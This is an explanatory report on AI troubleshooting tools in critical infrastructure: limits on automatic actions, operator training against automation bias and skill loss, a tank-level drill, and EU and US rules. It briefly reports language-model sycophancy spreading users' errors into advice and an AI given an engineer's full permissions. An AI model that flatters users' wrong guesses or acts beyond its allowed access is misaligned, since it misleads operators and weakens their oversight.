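TechTarget reports that Krafton, which also limits its AI to assisting people, wants it to operate autonomously someday. Two of the systems that Zhao and colleagues classified can already change a running service.

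Limited automatic action can be reasonable. Restarting a failed copy of a website in seconds is better than waking someone to approve the restart, and it leaves people more attention for difficult decisions. But repeated restarts can hide a fault, as with the payment service.

A rule that limits the tool's actions still works when its diagnosis is wrong. For example, the rule might allow the tool to restart one copy at a time, only while enough others are working, and no more than twice a day. Allowing the tool to act on "routine faults" relies on its diagnosis, and the expired certificate looked like a routine fault. The tool should have its own account, with permission to take only the allowed actions. In the Cost Explorer case, the AI reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer who used it.

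Limits of this kind seem safe enough to try on replaceable software. Long's position is better for shared equipment and physical plant, because a restart that takes seconds to order may take hours to recover from. Even there, read-only access doesn't remove the risk, because a person can still carry out a wrong suggestion, as happened at Meta.

### When there is no time to ask

Waiting for approval can do more harm than a wrong fix, for example when a tank is about to overflow and the approver isn't answering the phone. The organisation should decide beforehand who may act without approval in such cases, which actions they may take and when the exception ends.

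The operator should be able to point to a live reading that shows the danger. The word "urgent" in an AI's suggestion isn't enough. Losing readings from the pumping stations would not normally qualify as urgent, because the local controllers keep the pumps running, so the technician has time to call the engineer and, if necessary, send someone to look at the tanks.

An exception can let the operator act without waiting for a second person, but the operator should still state the expected effect and prepare a way to undo the action if there is one. The exception must never remove the checks that protect people on site, such as confirming that nobody is working on a line before energising it. If possible, the operator should take an action that gains time, such as closing an inlet valve, rather than attempt a complete repair.

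Someone who wasn't involved should review each exception within a day or two. The reviewer needs to establish what the operator knew at the time, whether the operator tried to reach an approver, and what the tool had suggested. The outcome alone doesn't prove whether the exception was justified. Punishing honest mistakes would encourage operators to hide exceptions. If the same action keeps needing an exception, either the approvers are too slow or the action is in the wrong row of the table.

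## Training operators and keeping their skills

Checks and approval rules only work if the people using them understand the system. The technician at the water utility could rule out a frozen gateway because the screen showed which log to check and what the possible entries meant. Without that guidance, the technician has to know where to look.

Training has three aims. Operators need to know the system well enough to think of causes other than the one the tool suggests, and to choose a check that distinguishes between them. They need to know how the tool fails, so that they run the check even when the suggestion sounds right. They also need to be able to work without the tool, which may be unavailable in an outage or give no useful suggestion. Meeting one aim doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a newcomer who has learned to distrust the tool may still be unable to diagnose a frozen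 gateway.

The evidence on training comes mostly from students in a spacecraft simulation, and from schools and medicine. None of it comes from operators who use language models in live outages.

### Letting trainees see the tool fail

People seem to learn more from seeing a tool fail than from being warned that it can. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested training based on such failures with 24 people who used an automated fault-diagnosis aid in a process-control simulation. Those who saw the aid occasionally fail during training later checked more of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. Since incomplete checking often leads people to follow a wrong diagnosis, the training should make this error rarer, though the researchers concluded that it might not remove the risk completely.

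*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) measured how often trained students followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. The 88 engineering students learned to diagnose seven spacecraft faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test before using the aid. They were warned that it could be wrong and told to always check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. At the end of the session, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had already received a wrong diagnosis, 2 followed this one (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

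The difference is large, but it rests on 11 errors, and the effect had to last two hours at most. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after its first failure and partly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses. The experiment doesn't show whether one bad suggestion in training would still make an operator careful six months later.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means reducing the bias to zero, but a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would still be worthwhile.

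Experiencing one kind of diagnostic-aid failure in training doesn't prepare operators for another kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) exposed half of their trainees to an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. When the aid later missed a fault, 18% of these trainees failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of those who had only received a warning. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment they describe, wrong diagnoses during training improved how trainees checked diagnoses but not how they monitored the system in quiet periods.

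Training for a suggestion tool therefore needs examples of wrong diagnoses, summaries that leave out an important alarm, and fixes from an outdated runbook. Testing people's knowledge of the system before they get the tool may also help. The students who had to pass a test looked at more than 90% of the relevant readings, while those in the missed-alarm experiment looked at about 60%. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the test may not be the reason for the gap.

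### Courses on using language models

Recent trials of AI-literacy training, which teaches people what language models can and can't do, have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that this training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint by Aru and colleagues in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations. Both can be true, since a student might ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer.

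Operators can also cause a wrong suggestion by how they ask. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Training participants in AI literacy and prompting made the model less likely to repeat their incorrect rankings. Their errors still spread into its advice, and when they did, both the advice and the participants' final results were worse. A technician who types "the gateway has frozen again, how do I restart it?" has already given the tool a diagnosis. Training should teach operators to enter the symptoms and readings first and leave out their own guess.

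Ibrahim and colleagues point out that although over-reliance is usually unintentional, people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An operator can therefore leave a course with a realistic view of the tool and still skip the check on a night shift. That may be why telling the student flight crews in the previous section to verify didn't clearly help them, while explaining the errors did.

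The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system as one possible remedy for automation bias. An organisation that has replayed past incidents can go beyond a general warning and show trainees how often its own tool was right for each type of fault, and a few of the wrong suggestions that sounded most convincing.

### Routine faults as practice for rare ones

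*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The person then has to do the hardest part of the job without the practice that the easy parts used to provide. Bainbridge argues that operators recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by acting and seeing the result. They will understand and remember little of classroom theory taught on its own.

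An experienced operator may become inexperienced after years of watching an automated process. Bainbridge adds that a supervisor called in to help will have the same problem unless they have kept up their own skills. She also mentions a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their manual skills.

Bainbridge also considered computers that, like suggestion tools, give advice and leave the action to a person. She argued that an operator who follows advice gets no practice in thinking. A technician who has restarted forty gateways on a tool's instructions has practised restarting gateways, but not finding out why one stopped.

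*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies the argument to software outages. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, now works at Rootly, an incident-management company. He predicts that AI will shorten the average incident, but that complex incidents will take much longer because responders will know their systems less well. He recommends incident simulations as a remedy, and Rootly has a partnership with a company that provides them.

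In the earlier example, routine outages lasted 27 minutes on average with the tool, and unfamiliar ones lasted 346. If lack of practice made the operator a quarter slower at diagnosing faults without help, routine outages would last 29 minutes and unfamiliar ones 389. The overall average would rise from 80 minutes to 89, eliminating almost all of the 10 minutes that the tool saved.

### Evidence that skills fade

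The measured evidence of skill loss comes from other kinds of work. In the spacecraft simulation, Manzey and colleagues found that students who had used the most automated aid, which carried out repairs once the user confirmed them, had difficulty when they went back to working by hand. The less automated versions didn't cause this problem, which is some reassurance about tools that only advise, though the students had used the aid only briefly.

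*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites a review reporting that endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, found precancerous growths less often when they went back to working without AI after a period of using it. These were trained doctors, so the decline suggests that people can lose a skill they already had. The finding doesn't show how long the loss lasts or whether practice restores the skill.

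Beginners may never acquire the skill at all. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in exams taken without it. Similarly, a new operator's record of closing tickets quickly with AI help is weak evidence of what they could do alone.

*Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, describes a similar conflict for trainee doctors. Structured help from a language model can improve their diagnoses at the time, but it may make them generate fewer hypotheses of their own. Operators need to be able to generate hypotheses when no old ticket fits the problem.

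### How AI can help people learn

AI doesn't have to weaken learning. Vaishya and Vaish, who worry mainly about lost skills, accept that it can give trainees feedback, flag findings they missed and help them recognise patterns. It can also organise information, which leaves a beginner more attention for the diagnosis. Thurner and colleagues heard that juniors in security teams can take their questions to a tool, but that isn't evidence that they learn more.

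The order of the steps in a training exercise probably matters most. Vaishya and Vaish recommend that trainees reach their own conclusion first, then see the AI's recommendation, compare the two and decide. A new technician could practice this on last week's tickets. They would read the symptoms, write down a likely cause and a way to check it, ask the tool for its diagnosis, and then read what the engineers found. Because no outage is in progress, the technician can work slowly and make mistakes without delaying a repair.

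Kalache suggests that responders ask an AI agent to explain which signals it examined and why it reached its diagnosis. He also warns that an explanation can't replace practice. Language models can also help with practice. In Rootly's simulation, the trainee investigates a failing online shop while answering interruptions from a chief executive and customer support team, all played by language models.

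### A programme in order

Training can begin with supervised shifts in which the newcomer first watches an experienced operator, then handles incidents while that operator watches. For the first few weeks, the newcomer should diagnose common faults without seeing the AI's suggestions, though the experienced operator can use the tool if an outage is urgent. The newcomer should also learn to read the state of the plant before taking over. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

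Trainees next work through simulated incidents with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Two wrong suggestions in ten, the rate of missed faults in one of the spacecraft experiments, is a reasonable start. If most suggestions in training are wrong, trainees will learn to reject them all. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it.

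A simulator needn't be expensive. Software teams often role-play an old outage, with one engineer describing what the trainee would see after each step. Grid operators rehearse blackouts on a model of the network, and nuclear operators train in replicas of their own control rooms. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and pictures are enough to teach faults that an operator can recognise from a steady display. Teaching faults that show up as a change over time takes a moving display, and only training for fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic replica.

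Trainees then do drills without the tool. In some drills, it should be off from the start, and in others the instructor should switch it off halfway through, since a real outage might also cut the connection to the model. General chatbots have to be off limits too. Kalache used a similar method at a software school he co-founded. After Dropbox told him that the school's graduates were poor at troubleshooting, he gave students broken systems to diagnose and repair.

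No simulator can prepare people for every fault. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows and the trainee doesn't. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

### When an operator may respond alone

Time in the job is a poor measure of skill, because an operator may go three months without a difficult incident. An organisation can instead ask operators to demonstrate each ability. The standards below are untested suggestions.

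| Ability | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| Knowing the system | Diagnoses every fault on the team's list of common ones without the tool |
| Knowing how the tool fails | In ten simulated incidents, runs a suitable check before acting on each suggestion, whether it is right or wrong |
| Working without the tool | Handles two incidents with it switched off, one of them unfamiliar |
| Knowing when to stop | Calls for help whenever a check contradicts the diagnosis and no runbook fits |

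The second standard covers how trainees check suggestions, because a few simulated incidents can't establish how often someone accepts wrong ones. If a trainee rejects all of five wrong suggestions, their true rate of accepting wrong suggestions could still be as high as 45%. If they reject ten out of ten, it could still be as high as 26%. The instructor learns more from watching how the trainee reaches each decision.

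Permission to respond alone should be specific to one system. A technician qualified on the pumping stations would need more practice before working alone on water treatment. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator's licence is similarly limited to a particular plant.

After that, operators need refreshers. Kalache notes that airline captains in the US must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, and he recommends regular simulations for on-call engineers too. Six months is a sensible first interval for a control room, but the organisation can test it. If operators do much worse in the drill after six months than after three, they need refreshers more often. Senior engineers who approve fixes should take part too, since they lose practice when the tool handles the routine faults.

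Operators can get some practice from live work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. With a suggestion tool, the operator could diagnose one low-risk incident per shift before opening the suggestion. If the organisation is running the randomised trial described earlier, the incidents without suggestions already provide practice. In the example above, though, a routine outage lasts 33 minutes longer without the tool, so practice should be limited to faults that aren't affecting customers.

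### A 45-minute drill

This drill is for a technician at the fictional water utility. It needs a display that replays changing readings, an instructor, and a colleague who plays the control-room supervisor on the phone. The instructor spends five minutes explaining that the AI's suggestions may be right or wrong and that the usual approval rules apply.

The first incident in the drill lasts ten minutes, and the tool's suggestion is right. One pumping station has stopped reporting after a power cut, and the tool suggests restarting its modem. The modem's status page confirms that it has failed to reconnect. If the tool were wrong in every incident, trainees would soon learn that the right answer in a drill is always to reject its suggestion.

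The second incident lasts 15 minutes. An alarm indicates that the water level in a storage tank has fallen from 4 metres to 3 in 20 minutes. The tool displays: "Start the standby pump. High demand caused six of seven similar incidents." But the level sensor is failing, and the tank still holds 4 metres of water. The tank is only 4.5 metres deep, so running the standby pump would make it overflow in about 20 minutes.

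The trainee can spot the mistake from four readings. The level graph shows a one-metre drop, which would mean a loss of 200 cubic metres because the tank's floor covers 200 square metres. But the inflow and outflow meters show that only about 3 cubic metres more left through the pipes than entered, so high demand can't be the cause. The remaining explanations are a leak or a faulty level sensor. The pressure at the bottom of the tank is steady at 0.39 bar, the pressure under 4 metres of water, so the level sensor is wrong. The trainee should leave the pump off, call the supervisor and ask for someone to inspect the tank.

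The instructor stays silent and notes which readings the trainee opens before deciding. Bahner and colleagues also tracked this, as the share of relevant readings that each person looked at. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

| What the trainee does | Points |
|---|---|
| Writes down a suspected cause before opening each suggestion | 1 per incident |
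| Opens the four tank readings before deciding | 1 per reading |
| Checks the modem's status and restarts it | 2 |
| Leaves the pump off and calls the supervisor about the tank | 2 |

A trainee who suspects a trap, looks only at the level graph and rejects both suggestions gets 3 points out of 10, although the tank doesn't overflow. A trainee who misreads the pressure and asks to start the pump, but does everything else correctly, gets 8 points despite making the dangerous error. Anyone who asks to start the pump should therefore do another drill, whatever their score.

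As soon as the trainee decides what to do about a pump, the instructor freezes and hides the display. Reichenbach and colleagues did much the same, then asked students what the aid had proposed, which readings they had looked at and how those readings fitted together. The answers show why a trainee followed a wrong suggestion.

| Why the trainee followed the suggestion | What to practise next |
|---|---|
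| Never opened the pressure reading | Running a check before acting |
| Opened it but can't recall the value | Writing down each value and what it implies |
| Recalls the value but believed the tool | More cases in which the tool is wrong |
| Recalls the value but didn't know what it meant | How pressure relates to the depth of water |

The last fifteen minutes are for these questions and the debrief. The trainee explains their reasoning first. The instructor then asks what the tool added and where it might have been wrong, as Vaishya and Vaish propose for surgical trainees. They review the seven old tickets and discuss why none mentions the sensor. The next drill should use a different fault, since the trainee will now remember to check the pressure. The instructor also has to keep the drill's ticket out of the archive, or the tool may later retrieve it as a real incident.

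## What official guidance and law require

Adopting the measures described so far is mostly up to each utility. The joint government guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. The European Union's rules on human oversight of AI are binding, but they won't apply to critical infrastructure until December 2027. Even then, they will probably exclude many suggestion tools, because the European Commission's draft interpretation leaves out most systems that only give advice.

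### The joint guidance on operational technology

The guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA published on 3 December 2025. It imposes no legal duties. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber-security agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

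CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that relying too much on AI can lead to omission errors. They also warn that staff may misread an AI's output and take the wrong action, or lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

That wording doesn't rule out advice. The agencies' list of AI uses includes recommendations that support an operator's decisions, so an LLM could presumably suggest starting a pump as long as a person decides whether to do it. But the agencies justify the warning by saying that AI can invent information and mislead the people who decide, which applies to suggestions too. If a newcomer accepts whatever the LLM suggests, the LLM is in effect making the safety decision. A cautious utility might therefore let the LLM find runbooks and readings but not recommend actions on physical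 equipment that could hurt someone.

For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest using the organisation's existing process for reviewing and recording planned changes, known as change management. This suits their example, maintenance advice, but during an outage the organisation would need a faster process, such as the approval rules described earlier.

The agencies want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or what they can see and hear. They also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, separate from the identities of users and other machines. When a person carries out an AI suggestion, the control system may record only that person's command, in which case reviewers need both logs to see that the suggestion came from the AI.

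The organisation should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation, and should set minimum performance levels and stop using the AI if it falls below them. The agencies also say that contracts should require the supplier to tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and should let the customer control when AI features are on or off.

The agencies prefer sending data out of the OT network to giving an AI system permanent access to it. This security recommendation could make the system's suggestions worse if an organisation applies it without enough thought. For example, the invented water utility could export its gateway's connection log automatically, but someone would have to realise before the outage that the tool needs the log.

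The agencies also encourage operators to ask for explanations of AI output, although they consider it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for OT. The experiments with factual questions and used cars give further reason to doubt that they are.

The guidance tells organisations to define roles and responsibilities but leaves them to decide who may approve a gateway restart, how quickly that person must answer, and whether operators new to the system need closer supervision.

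### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For an AI troubleshooting tool, the provider might be a software company and the deployer a water utility.

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

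- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The second item names automation bias, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. AI troubleshooting tools fit that description. The duty is to enable operators to be aware of the bias, but awareness may not change what they do. Reminders to verify had no clear effect on the student flight crews. A provider might try to meet this duty with an on-screen warning, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough, since Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

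Discussing this provision in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. The provider controls how a suggestion is worded and what appears first on the screen, while the deployer decides how many people work the night shift and whether anyone has time to check. An operator may follow a wrong suggestion because of both companies' choices, so neither can fix the problem alone.

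Article 14's two-person rule applies only to certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. It doesn't require a second person to confirm a suggested restart, so the organisation still sets its own approval rules for outages, even for a high-risk tool.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum length of service, so a utility could assign a technician in their third week, but it would have to be able to justify that the technician was competent.

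### When a suggestion tool counts as high-risk

The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property.

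The Commission published draft guidelines on this high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system must meet three conditions to be high-risk. It must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its deployer must be an organisation that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. A deployer doesn't have to tell the provider about its designation, but it can require a compliant product in its purchasing documents.

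The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify. The table applies them to five versions of a suggestion tool, assuming the deployer is a critical entity. The last column is an interpretation, not a ruling.

| What the tool does | Closest example from the Commission | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a fix for a data centre's network in old tickets and runbooks | Managing trouble tickets, or answering questions from a technical guide for network maintenance: not high-risk | Not high-risk |
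| Suggests how to restore readings from pumping stations | None that is close | Probably not high-risk, since the pumps run without the readings |
| Predicts that sewage will overflow into drinking water and suggests a response | Predicting such an overflow: high-risk | High-risk |
| Warns a grid control room of a possible outage and leaves the response to the operator | Detecting incidents to prevent outages: not high-risk | Not high-risk |
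| Interprets abnormal grid readings and advises on a shutdown | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown: high-risk | Probably high-risk |

The last row is open to some doubt. The Commission says a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check is not high-risk, because it only enriches the operator's decision. The difference may be that the system in the last row supports decisions about critical functions. But the Commission also does not count systems that forecast grid imbalances as high-risk. It accepts that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

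The Commission excludes outage warnings because a false warning doesn't create an outage. That reason is also hard to extend to troubleshooting, since an operator who acts on a false diagnosis can cause an outage, as happened at the pumping stations. A provider could reply that the operator's decision comes between the advice and the harm. The Commission's examples mostly support that reply, but it classes a translation tool for transport control centres as high-risk even though the tool only helps people understand each other.

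If the final guidelines keep this approach, many suggestion tools will be exempt from the oversight rules because a person makes the decision. Yet Article 14 singles out recommendation systems because people may follow them without thinking. The exemption relies on the operator to catch mistakes, which inexperienced operators are less able to do.

Under the Commission's draft, a human decision seems to count for less as a safeguard in employment. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that a system may still be high-risk when a person formally makes the final decision. Typical examples include systems that evaluate employees' performance. If a utility used its suggestion tool to score operators on how quickly they closed tickets or how often they accepted advice, the tool might become high-risk under the employment rules, even if its troubleshooting function did not make it so.

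Classification depends on the intended purpose, so an ordinary chatbot doesn't become a safety component just because an operator pastes an alarm into it. But an organisation that formally adopts a general tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act.

None of these examples is binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The consultation closed in June 2026, but Legal 500 still called the guidelines a draft in mid-November.

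### When the rules start to apply

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) both confirm the new date. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new date doesn't depend on when technical standards are ready.

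A high-risk system that meets those standards counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official detail yet on what effective oversight of a suggestion tool would involve.

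Tools already in use before 2 December 2027 fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. McCann FitzGerald notes an exception for systems that public authorities use, which must comply by 2 August 2030. This could matter to a city-run water service. It will be difficult to decide whether replacing the model in an LLM tool counts as a significant change, since the screen may stay the same.

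Two of the Act's duties already apply to tools that aren't high-risk. According to Legal 500, employers have had to ensure since February 2025 that staff who use AI understand how it works and what its risks are. Since August 2026, people must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Knowing that they were dealing with AI didn't prevent the Meta incident, so the first duty probably matters more here.

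### Rules about operators and incidents

Other rules affect suggestion tools indirectly by regulating the people who run essential services. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires operators who run the high-voltage network in real time to hold a certificate under its standard PER-003. Another standard, PER-005, requires training for the tasks they perform at their own company. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators need a licence under Part 55 of the federal energy regulations. They must pass a written examination and an operating test, then complete regular requalification training.

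These requirements predate LLM suggestion tools. They make it less likely that a complete beginner will be alone at the controls, but a qualified operator can still be new to the tool and not know how it fails.

Banks and payment companies in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. They must record IT incidents, identify and address root causes, and test, approve and verify changes to their systems. If a bank's payment service had the memory fault described earlier, a ticket that ended with "restarted service, resolved" would probably not meet these requirements, whether a person or an AI tool suggested the restart.

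The joint OT guidance also recommends the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document both human oversight and operators' proficiency with the AI system. Its provision on proficiency comes closer to addressing inexperience than the joint guidance does.

| Document and status | Whom it binds | Oversight | Training | Records |
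|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint OT guidance, December 2025 | Nobody | A person involved in critical decisions; recommendations go through change management | AI basics, checks against other sensors, manual skills | AI inputs and outputs, under a separate identity |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for Annex III, from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | People can understand, disregard and stop the system, and are aware of automation bias | Overseers need competence, training and authority | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months |
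| AI Act, literacy duty, since February 2025 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | No specific rule | Staff understand the AI they use | No specific rule |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Nobody | Defined and documented by the organisation | Operators' proficiency assessed | Written oversight and proficiency processes |
| DORA, since January 2025 | Financial companies in the EU | Approval and verification of IT changes | Resilience training for staff | Incidents, root causes and changes |
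| NERC PER-003, in force | Organisations that run the North American high-voltage grid | No rule on AI advice | Certified operators | Proof of certification |
| US reactor operator rules (Part 55), in force | Reactor operators and their employers | No rule on AI advice | Examination, operating test and requalification | Requalification records |
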